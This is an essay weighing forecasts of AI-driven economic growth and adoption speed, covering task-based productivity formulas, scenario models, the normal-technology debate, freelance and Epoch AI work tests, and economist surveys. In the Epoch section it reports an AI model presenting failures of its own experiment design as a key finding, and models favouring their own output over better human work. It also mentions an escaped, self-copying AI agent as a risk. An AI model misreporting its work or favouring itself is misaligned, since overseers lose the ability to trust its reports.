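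Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach but questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data, and they estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. Moderate disagreements about each number can produce a gap this large because the numbers are multiplied together. If 40 percent of tasks are exposed, firms can profitably automate half of those, and each automated task costs 30 percent less, the gain over ten years is 6 percent instead of 0.75 percent.

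Goldman Sachs also started from a list of tasks and estimated that widespread adoption of generative AI could add around 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Cunningham (2025) reports in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* that the bank's economists thought AI could replace up to a quarter of current work.

The formula is a good way to check a forecast because it shows what someone has to believe to accept it. It works best for small changes, though, and it leaves out new products and faster research. Acemoglu published his estimate in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks, so his figures for the share of tasks and the savings are probably too low now. His conclusion that the effect is small could still be right for the next few years if companies adopt AI slowly.

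### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a fuller version of this model for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company. (Anton Korinek was an organiser of "We Must Act Now", and Jones is Charles Jones.) They begin by multiplying four numbers. The first is workers' share of income in 2024, which was 60 percent. In the middle scenario for the start of 2030, AI can affect 30 percent of the tasks that people do, companies use it for 40 percent of that work, and it makes the work about 57 percent more productive, which is 0.45 in logarithms:

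0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Total factor productivity therefore rises by about 3 percent. GDP rises by more, because higher returns lead people to invest in more machines.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on that work | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
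| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP in the model grows by 2 percent a year, so AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth in the modest scenario. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030.

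They estimate that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14 percent of tasks and people use it for a tenth of that work, so it handles about 1.4 percent of the total. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches 30 percent by the start of 2030, which would require it to more than double every year.

The investment it requires is even harder to believe. The capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Since capital is worth 3.5 years of output in the model, the extra machines and buildings are worth nearly two years of GDP, and companies would have to add most of them after 2027. By late 2026, American investment in AI hardware had risen by about 2 percent of GDP a year. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but reply that investors around the world can finance computing equipment and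 companies can build it in a year or two. That supports rapid investment, but hardly on this scale. The 15 percent figure is therefore more useful as an illustration of what such growth would require than as a forecast for 2030.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are improving explosively, and still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They consider 4–5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they don't offer it as a forecast. They argue that double-digit growth depends on all of the following:

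1. Companies automate quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

These conditions are linked, since AI that can automate the whole economy can probably automate research too. They may not all be necessary. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth exceeds 15 percent even though AI has made the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger. Very rapid automation might be enough for a few years of double-digit growth, but sustaining it for decades would require continued improvements in technology.

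How much AI speeds up growth depends on how much work it automates and how quickly. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ about 62 percent of American workers. If AI did all of that work for free and everyone moved to the remaining jobs, output would be at most 2.7 times today's, according to the bottleneck formula. Over 15 years, that would mean growth of at most 6.7 percent a year, and reaching 10 percent would take robots or other improvements. Over seven years, it would mean at most 15 percent a year.

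Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reply that assuming fixed proportions is too strict. In their model, people can substitute somewhat between tasks, and AI workers keep multiplying. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth passes 30 percent a year once AI has automated about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. This is a good argument against the view that growth cannot accelerate until AI does everything, but it does not show that companies will automate half of all tasks soon.

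When something becomes cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, and its growth then adds less to GDP growth. Suppose the output of automated industries grows by 30 percent a year and everything else by 2 percent. If automated industries receive half of all spending, the economy grows by 16 percent. If falling prices reduce their share to a tenth, the economy grows by less than 5 percent, even though their output is growing just as fast. Computers, for example, have improved enormously since the 1980s, but information technology still accounts for only a few percent of the economy's income.

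In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards goods that people value partly because a person provided them, such as live performances or personal care. The best reply is that people may care less about who provides a good than they think. Millions of people talk to AI companions, even though friendship ought to be one of the last things they would accept from a machine. New AI products could also attract spending that nobody can foresee, as smartphones did. Even so, land, raw materials and other people's time will stay scarce, so some shift in spending is very likely.

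**Buyers and investment.** In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while capital owners' income is 81 percent higher. Wealthy owners may not want to buy that much more, and firms will not build factories for customers they don't expect to have.

Automation is unlikely to cause a permanent shortage of buyers. Somebody receives the income from everything that firms sell, and those who don't spend it on goods can spend it on more data centres and robots. Governments can also tax the owners and pay the workers. A shortage lasting five years is harder to rule out, because a government might act late and investors might lose confidence.

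**Cyberattacks.** The weak links that slow AI's benefits could also let its harms arrive quickly, because an attacker needs to break only one. Jones gives the example of using AI to hack the financial system. This risk is a strong reason for caution but a weaker reason to doubt that growth will be fast. An attack that stopped a tenth of the economy for a month would cost less than 1 percent of a year's output, and most businesses would then reopen. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. If growth would otherwise be well above 10 percent, attacks would have to be very destructive and frequent to hold it below that level, or frighten companies into using much less AI.

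### Automated research

Research matters most to growth over several decades, because an economy can gain only once from replacing workers. The best evidence that AI can produce important new ideas is its mathematical results of 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

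By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone can verify the counterexample extremely quickly, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

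Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A proof requires no laboratory, and checking it usually takes much less time than finding it. Engineers with an idea for a new battery, by contrast, have to build it, charge it thousands of times and work out how to manufacture it.

The economist Ben Jones of Northwestern University, who makes a similar argument about weak links, has estimated with co-authors how much this difference matters. If AI did all the research work that requires no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). The economists also estimate that wide use of current AI could double research output in some fields.

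Under the formula for ideas, a permanent fourfold increase in all research would eventually make the stock of ideas about 62 percent larger. If most of that gain took 20 years to arrive, it would add between two and two and a half percentage points to annual growth. That would be a huge improvement, but growth would stay well below 10 percent unless better ideas kept increasing the amount of research.

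That is most likely to happen in AI research, because so much of it is done on computers. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that when its researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent of them without help in October, compared with 23 percent in March. Success varied from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. If AI did 46 percent of all research work, research could go at most 1.85 times as fast, according to the bottleneck formula. The real gain is probably smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to find out which attempts failed.

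Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, though Kavukcuoglu may have been describing something newer.

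In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are a small sample, and companies have since released better models. However, Epoch AI found similar problems that November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). On research tasks from Epoch's own work, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

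*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found a very different result in a narrower test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the human experts' attempts, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. AI therefore has some research judgement. It seems to choose experiments well when somebody else has set the problem, but to do worse when it has to carry out a whole project and recognise what matters in the results.

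There is also some evidence that progress in AI is getting more expensive. EconoTimes describes a chart that compares AI spending with an index of AI ability tracked by METR. Each $1 billion of spending coincided with a gain of 6.58 points in 2024, but only 0.76 points in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the newer spending pays for serving customers, not for research, so the true decline is probably smaller. But if each improvement is harder than the last, research would have to speed up considerably just to keep AI improving at its current pace.

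As of late 2026, AI does a large and rapidly growing part of AI research, but people still limit how fast the research goes. This could change within a few years if agents become reliable at the remaining tasks, since the gain from automation is greatest when the last human tasks disappear. Korinek and colleagues say their small estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound, because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

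### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 Moll put money on his view, under terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that in some quarter up to the end of 2033, real American GDP per person will have risen at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count. The terms also exclude AI systems from the population, even if official statistics come to include them.

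At odds of four to one, the bet is fair if such growth has a 20 percent chance. Moll presumably thinks the chance is lower and MacAskill thinks it is higher, but the stakes do not show by how much. Money is also worth less to someone who has become much richer, so people who expect explosive growth may demand better odds than their beliefs alone would justify. (MacAskill avoids part of this problem because his winnings would go to charity.)

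The bet is an imperfect test of Moll and Imas's argument. Growth of 12 percent in 2033 would prove them wrong about double-digit growth, but Moll would still win. Explosive growth in 2036 would fall within the period their essay covers but come too late for the bet. The bet at least commits both sides to a date and a number, which Firth-Butterfield and Ermon did not give in 2017.

### Whether 4 to 5 percent growth would be profound

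Moll and Imas call growth of 4–5 percent "massive", and they are right if it lasts. An economy growing at 4.7 percent would be almost 50 percent larger after 15 years than if it had grown at 2 percent, and more than twice as large after 30 years. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, the historian Ian Morris points out that the world economy would be about 30 times its present size after another century of 3.5 percent growth. He doubts it could get there by doing more of what it does now, because there are not enough of the resources it currently uses.

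American GDP grew by 4.7 percent in 1999, at the height of enthusiasm for the internet, but few people would call that year a turning point in history. Several decades of growth at that rate would be new for a country that already has the most advanced technology, since neither electricity nor computers raised American growth above its usual 2 percent for long. That rate would also be well above the world's average in the twentieth century, when slower growth was enough to transform daily life almost everywhere.

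How income is distributed matters as much as how fast it grows. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, growth is 5.4 percent, the fastest in decades, but workers' share of income falls by about four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Pay in cognitive jobs, such as office work, is slightly lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs is almost 6 percent higher.

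Thirty years of such growth would probably count as transformative on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, and perhaps as radically transformative if it also brought large gains in health. Conversable Economist suggests that longer healthy lives could matter more than the extra output. Jones expects AI to change the world far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, although he thinks the large economic gains will be slow to arrive. People can therefore reject forecasts of double-digit growth and still expect AI to bring profound change.

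## The argument that adoption will be slow

How much AI speeds up economic growth depends partly on how soon companies use it for most of their work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this will take decades, even if the technology itself improves quickly. The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gave the normal technology view its name.

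Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", but they also apply that term to electricity and the internet, and they accept that AI could transform the economy as those did. A reviewer for Jotwell thought the phrase was clever enough to become a slogan but expected people to misinterpret it.

The phrase "normal technology" covers a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation to treat AI as a tool that people can control without drastic policies. Someone can accept the description and still doubt the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities to the prediction, but they call it their median outcome. If they mean that literally, they see a 50 percent chance that change will come faster than they describe, which matters for deciding how much to prepare.

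### From invention to use

Their prediction depends on four claims:

1. AI affects the world when people use it, not when someone invents it.
2. Use develops in stages, and each stage takes time.
3. Better models do not remove the main causes of delay.
4. The delays add up to decades.

The first claim is hard to dispute for productivity, since a model that nobody uses produces nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to risks, which they expect to come mainly from deployment. This is less certain, because an AI agent that escaped from its developer and copied itself could do harm before anyone had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that possibility separately, as a misalignment problem.

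The stages are methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate them with software. Language models are a method, and a code editor with a built-in language model is a product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. His example of adaptation is "extreme personalization", which presumably means that people routinely get software made just for them.

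The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay supports by describing several causes of delay, including safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are harder to test.

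The medical software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. This is a good reason for hospitals to be careful, but weaker evidence that they will be, because they were already using the tool when the problem was discovered.

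Narayanan and Kapoor reply that careless companies usually lose their market. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo has been cautious and leads on safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and bad writing in a consultant's report is much harder to notice than a car crash.

Real-world testing also causes delay. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because each round had to be done safely on real roads. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, and societies limit how many they allow.

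### How factories adopted electricity

The fourth claim, that the delays add up to decades, depends mainly on history. Michael Faraday showed in 1831 that a moving magnet can generate an electric current, but practical dynamos did not go on sale until about 1870. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. The stages overlapped, so these durations are approximate:

| Stage | What happened | Time taken |
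|---|---|---|
| From method to product | Faraday's discovery led to commercial dynamos | 40 years |
| Early adoption | Electric motors came to supply about 5% of the power in American factories, by 1900 | 30 years |
| Adaptation | Motors came to supply more than half of that power, by about 1920, and productivity rose quickly in the following decade | 20–30 years |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and owners had to place each machine where a belt from the shaft could reach it. The first owners to switch to electricity often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little.

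Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's power station opened. The large gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of production. Owners had to learn the new layouts by experiment. Workers gained more autonomy, so firms had to change how they hired and trained people.

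Some of this delay had causes that matter less for AI. Power companies had to build generating stations and string wires, and factory owners with working steam engines had little reason to scrap them. AI needs new data centres, but it reaches most users through computers they already own. Like the factory owners, though, users of AI still need to find a better way of organising their work, and nobody knows how long that will take.

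### Whether AI is spreading faster

AI has gone through the early stages much faster than electricity did. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. ChatGPT followed in 2022, and a quarter of American businesses used AI by December 2026. That took less than ten years, while electricity took about 70 to reach 5 percent of factory power.

But the 5 percent for electricity is a share of power used, while the quarter for AI is a share of businesses, including those that hardly use it. A closer equivalent to the electricity figure is Korinek and colleagues' estimate that AI handled about 1.4 percent of work tasks in mid-2026. By that measure, AI is still at an earlier stage than electricity was in 1900, though it took much less time to get there.

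Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with older figures. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Personal computers had reached just 20 percent of adults after three years. But computers were expensive, and people who bought one may have used it far more, so Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption could be slower than PC adoption was.

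Newer evidence points to faster adoption. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI found near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Lower prices let people try AI on many tasks where it will probably fail, which is one way to discover where it works, but they do not shorten drug trials or change laws.

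People can also adopt AI without waiting for an institution to approve it, as students did before their schools had a policy, but the results are not always good. In a survey of 1,150 American workers, 40 percent had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work, in the previous month, and they or a colleague had to redo it. The researchers estimate that this costs an organisation of 10,000 people $9 million a year (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). This looks like early electrification, when owners had bought electric motors but had not yet rearranged their factories.

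### Whether AI can do the adapting

AI can help redesign the work it takes over, which the dynamo could not do for factories. For example, an agent can write software to connect a hospital's records to a new scheduling system, draft the training material and answer staff questions.

Suppose that adapting to AI would otherwise take 20 years, with ten spent on design, software and training, and ten on approvals, negotiation and trial and error with real customers. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the total falls to 11 years. Making the first part a hundred times as fast saves less than one more year. The second part is a bottleneck, so its length matters much more than how good AI becomes at the first.

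Narayanan and Kapoor expect that part to be large. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so each one may have to learn through its own trial and error. Companies are also reluctant to share sensitive data, which prevents an AI system from learning in many firms at once. These obstacles may shrink, however. An AI agent that reads every message and attends every meeting would pick up a lot of unwritten knowledge, if employees and regulators allowed it.

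A new company can avoid much of the delay by organising itself around AI from the start and taking customers from firms slow to change. Something similar happened with electricity, since the builder of a new factory could choose the better layout immediately. This seriously weakens the estimate that adoption will take decades in industries such as design or software, where anyone can start a business. It weakens the estimate much less in medicine or aviation, where a new company needs the same approvals as an old one.

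### Alexander's reply and the fast adopters

The writer Scott Alexander thinks the argument starts from a wrong premise. He replies to it in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The group expects AI to begin improving itself between 2027 and 2035. It expects the resulting models to be so capable that calculations about what AI cannot do would no longer matter.

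Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent this. AI research takes place in a few companies that want to use the newest models and need little permission to do so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up 62 percent in a month. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000. When researchers were asked how much of their team's headcount they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone who gives that answer must think agents raise each person's output by at least two-thirds.

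Narayanan and Kapoor had already addressed much of this reply in their original essay. They argue that adoption would still take decades even if research improved AI arbitrarily fast. They also expect AI's role in AI research to keep growing gradually, as it has for years, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. They doubt that AI alone will be much more capable than people working with AI, except in a few areas such as chess, where calculation speed is decisive.

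Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, draws the opposite lesson from chess. He told Jones that people and AI would do better together than either would alone, but that using AI alone would eventually be more efficient, as it became in chess. This disagreement matters more than the one about adoption. Institutions can keep control of the pace of adoption as long as people working with AI do as well as AI alone. If AI alone does better, competitors will have a strong reason to remove people from the work, which will also remove some of the delays.

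Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is convincing for AI systems that act only with permission, but it does not cover systems that act without it, or armies, which may adopt AI much faster than companies do. If AI's most profound effect is on war, the normal technology view could be right about the economy and still be a poor guide to how urgently we need to prepare.

Alexander's forecast also has problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares "AI 2027" and similar forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. The forecasts rely on how long a task AI can complete in benchmarks, which tend to use tidy tasks that a computer can grade. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

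That is good evidence against the fastest timelines, but not against rapid progress. OpenAI also estimates that its agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October. A self-improvement loop that began in 2033 would still fall within Alexander's range.

The 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* makes many of the same points as Alexander's reply, with another year of evidence, though its author had not seen the reply before publishing. The author suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's view stays popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be why it is popular, but it doesn't affect whether the view is correct.

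### Paid freelance work

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness because the easier a task is to grade, the less it resembles professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, and a lawyer's hardest work is preparing a case on which experts could disagree.

The Remote Labor Index avoids much of this problem. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026)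 describes one in which the AI has to re-create a client's engagement ring as a design.

When the index came out, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 percent. The November 2026 scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | AI system | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
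| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score rose from 2.5 percent to 41.3 percent in 13 months. A client with a typical $600 project can try AI first and hire a freelancer if the result is poor. With a 2.5 percent chance of success, this saves money on average only if running the AI and checking its work cost less than $15. With a 41.3 percent chance, the limit is about $248. In 2025 few clients could have checked an animation or a building design cheaply enough to save money this way, but in late 2026 many could.

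This is strong evidence that AI can now do a good deal of paid work from start to finish, including work with no single right answer. It does not refute the normal technology view, which allows for rapid progress in methods and products. Interest in that view surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that anyone persuaded by the disappointment may not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, an impressive model is not evidence against the thesis.

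Freelance projects also leave out much of what slows companies down. Each has a written brief and a finished product, which the client can accept or reject without consulting anyone. An employee has to find out what the task is, get information from colleagues and deal with the consequences of the work a year later.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

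A score of 65 percent still meant that someone had to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Such an error is worse than an unfinished task because a manager in a hurry might believe the false finding.

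In November Epoch tested six newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. That gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for using AI to check AI.

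The result sounds worse than it is, for two reasons. First, Epoch drops tasks once AI can do them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. AI will always fail a test that keeps only the tasks it still can't do. Second, Epoch adopted the new method quickly, so a small organisation with no regulator to satisfy doesn't necessarily need decades to change at least one step of its work.

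The other reason is that a task counts as done only when everything is right. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 90 percent of the time, it gets the whole task right only 35 percent of the time. Raising the rate for each requirement to 98 percent raises complete success to 82 percent. Modest improvements in quality can therefore suddenly increase the number of tasks that nobody has to fix. This makes low adoption today a poor guide to adoption in three years, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about every other cause of delay.

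### What would count against each side

Electric motors took about 20 years to go from 5 percent to half of the power in American factories. If AI goes from 1.4 percent of work to half by the early 2030s, the view that adoption will be slow is wrong about the economy. That view would also be weaker if hospitals, courts and banks let complex models make important decisions without human review within a year or two of their release, and no series of serious failures followed.

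Narayanan and Kapoor have made two other predictions that can be checked sooner. They expect AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly beat teams of experienced forecasters, adoption might still be slow, but Narayanan and Kapoor would find it much harder to defend their belief that people with AI can keep up with AI alone.

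Alexander's forecast would be wrong if no self-improvement loop had begun by 2035, but that is too late to help anyone plan. An earlier sign that it was wrong would be agents completing nearly all of OpenAI's day-long research tasks while the company's models improved no faster than before. In that case, something other than researchers' time would be limiting progress, such as computing power or the wait for experiments to finish.

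The freelance market offers a test within the next few years. If AI reaches 90 percent on the Remote Labor Index and clients are still paying people about as much for the same kinds of projects three years later, capability was clearly not the main obstacle, and the argument for slow adoption will be much stronger. If those payments instead collapse within a year, AI will have spread about as fast as it improved, at least where one client can decide alone, though hospitals and airlines could still take decades to adopt it.

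## Expert forecasts and the charge of exaggeration

Most of these tests will take years, so anyone who has to plan now depends partly on forecasts. The most detailed evidence of what economists expect comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a survey about AI and the American economy that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

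Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 3 percent finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who finished were younger, less published and more often European than those who did not. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and location, which changed the results little. But weighting cannot correct for a difference in opinion between economists who are willing to spend eight hours on questions about AI and those who are not.

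### Three scenarios for 2030

Participants gave probabilities to three descriptions of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
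- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

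| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | GDP growth per year, 2045–49 | The same, if progress is rapid (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts (companies and policy) | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

The median economist also expected growth of 2.5 percent a year for 2025–29, barely above the recent average of 2.4 percent, though most official and private forecasts are lower, at around 2 percent. If progress is rapid, the median rises to 3.3 percent, with a range from 1.2 to 5.5 percent.

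In the rapid case, economists also expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that drop, or roughly 10 million workers, to AI. The share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households would rise from 71 percent to 80 percent, a level last seen in 1939. Yet unemployment, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, would be only 6 percent.

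To explain why such capable machines would add so little growth, economists most often cited the decades that passed before electricity and personal computers raised productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper for general readers, reports that the fifth of participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else. A few of them doubted that American GDP would still mean much in such a world.

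The economists' rapid case is more pessimistic about adoption than it looks. At 3.5 percent growth, the economy of 2050 would be 25 percent larger than in their main forecast. Under the bottleneck formula, output rises by 25 percent when AI takes over a fifth of all labour. So the median economist expects AI to take over about a fifth of work, beyond what would have happened anyway, in the twenty years after machines become better and cheaper than people at most of it. Rules, habits and a preference for human service could slow adoption that much, but this requires a stronger claim about slow adoption than Narayanan and Kapoor make.

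### What the experts disagree about

Tom Cunningham, an organiser of "We Must Act Now", concluded in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the variation in economists' forecasts into four parts. For GDP growth in 2025–29, the shares are:

| Source of variation | Share |
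|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% |

Most of the variation therefore comes from individual economists' uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. The typical economist is very unsure what will happen, even after being told how good AI will be. Economists do disagree to some extent, but far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive.

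For example, two economists might both expect 2 percent growth unless AI progress is rapid. If they agree that rapid progress would bring 4 percent growth, but one thinks it has a 10 percent chance and the other 30 percent, their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 2.6 percent. If they instead agree on a 20 percent chance, but one expects 3 percent growth in that case and the other expects 7, their forecasts are 2.2 and 3.0 percent, a gap twice as large.

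The result partly reflects how little economists' forecasts differ between scenarios. Their median forecast for 2025–29 is 2.0 percent if progress is slow and 3.3 percent if it is rapid, so even a large disagreement about the pace of progress can't change the forecast much. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability below 17 percent and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent, so the row about economics must include some of their disagreement about AI.

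The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. Someone who expects AI slightly better than the description and someone who expects superintelligence would both choose it, but their growth forecasts would differ because they are imagining different levels of AI. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, since participants' written explanations mostly assumed similar capabilities. But they accept that the survey may not represent the most extreme views in the AI industry. Both conclusions could then be right, because Cunningham's is about the gap between economists and AI executives, while Karger's is about differences among economists.

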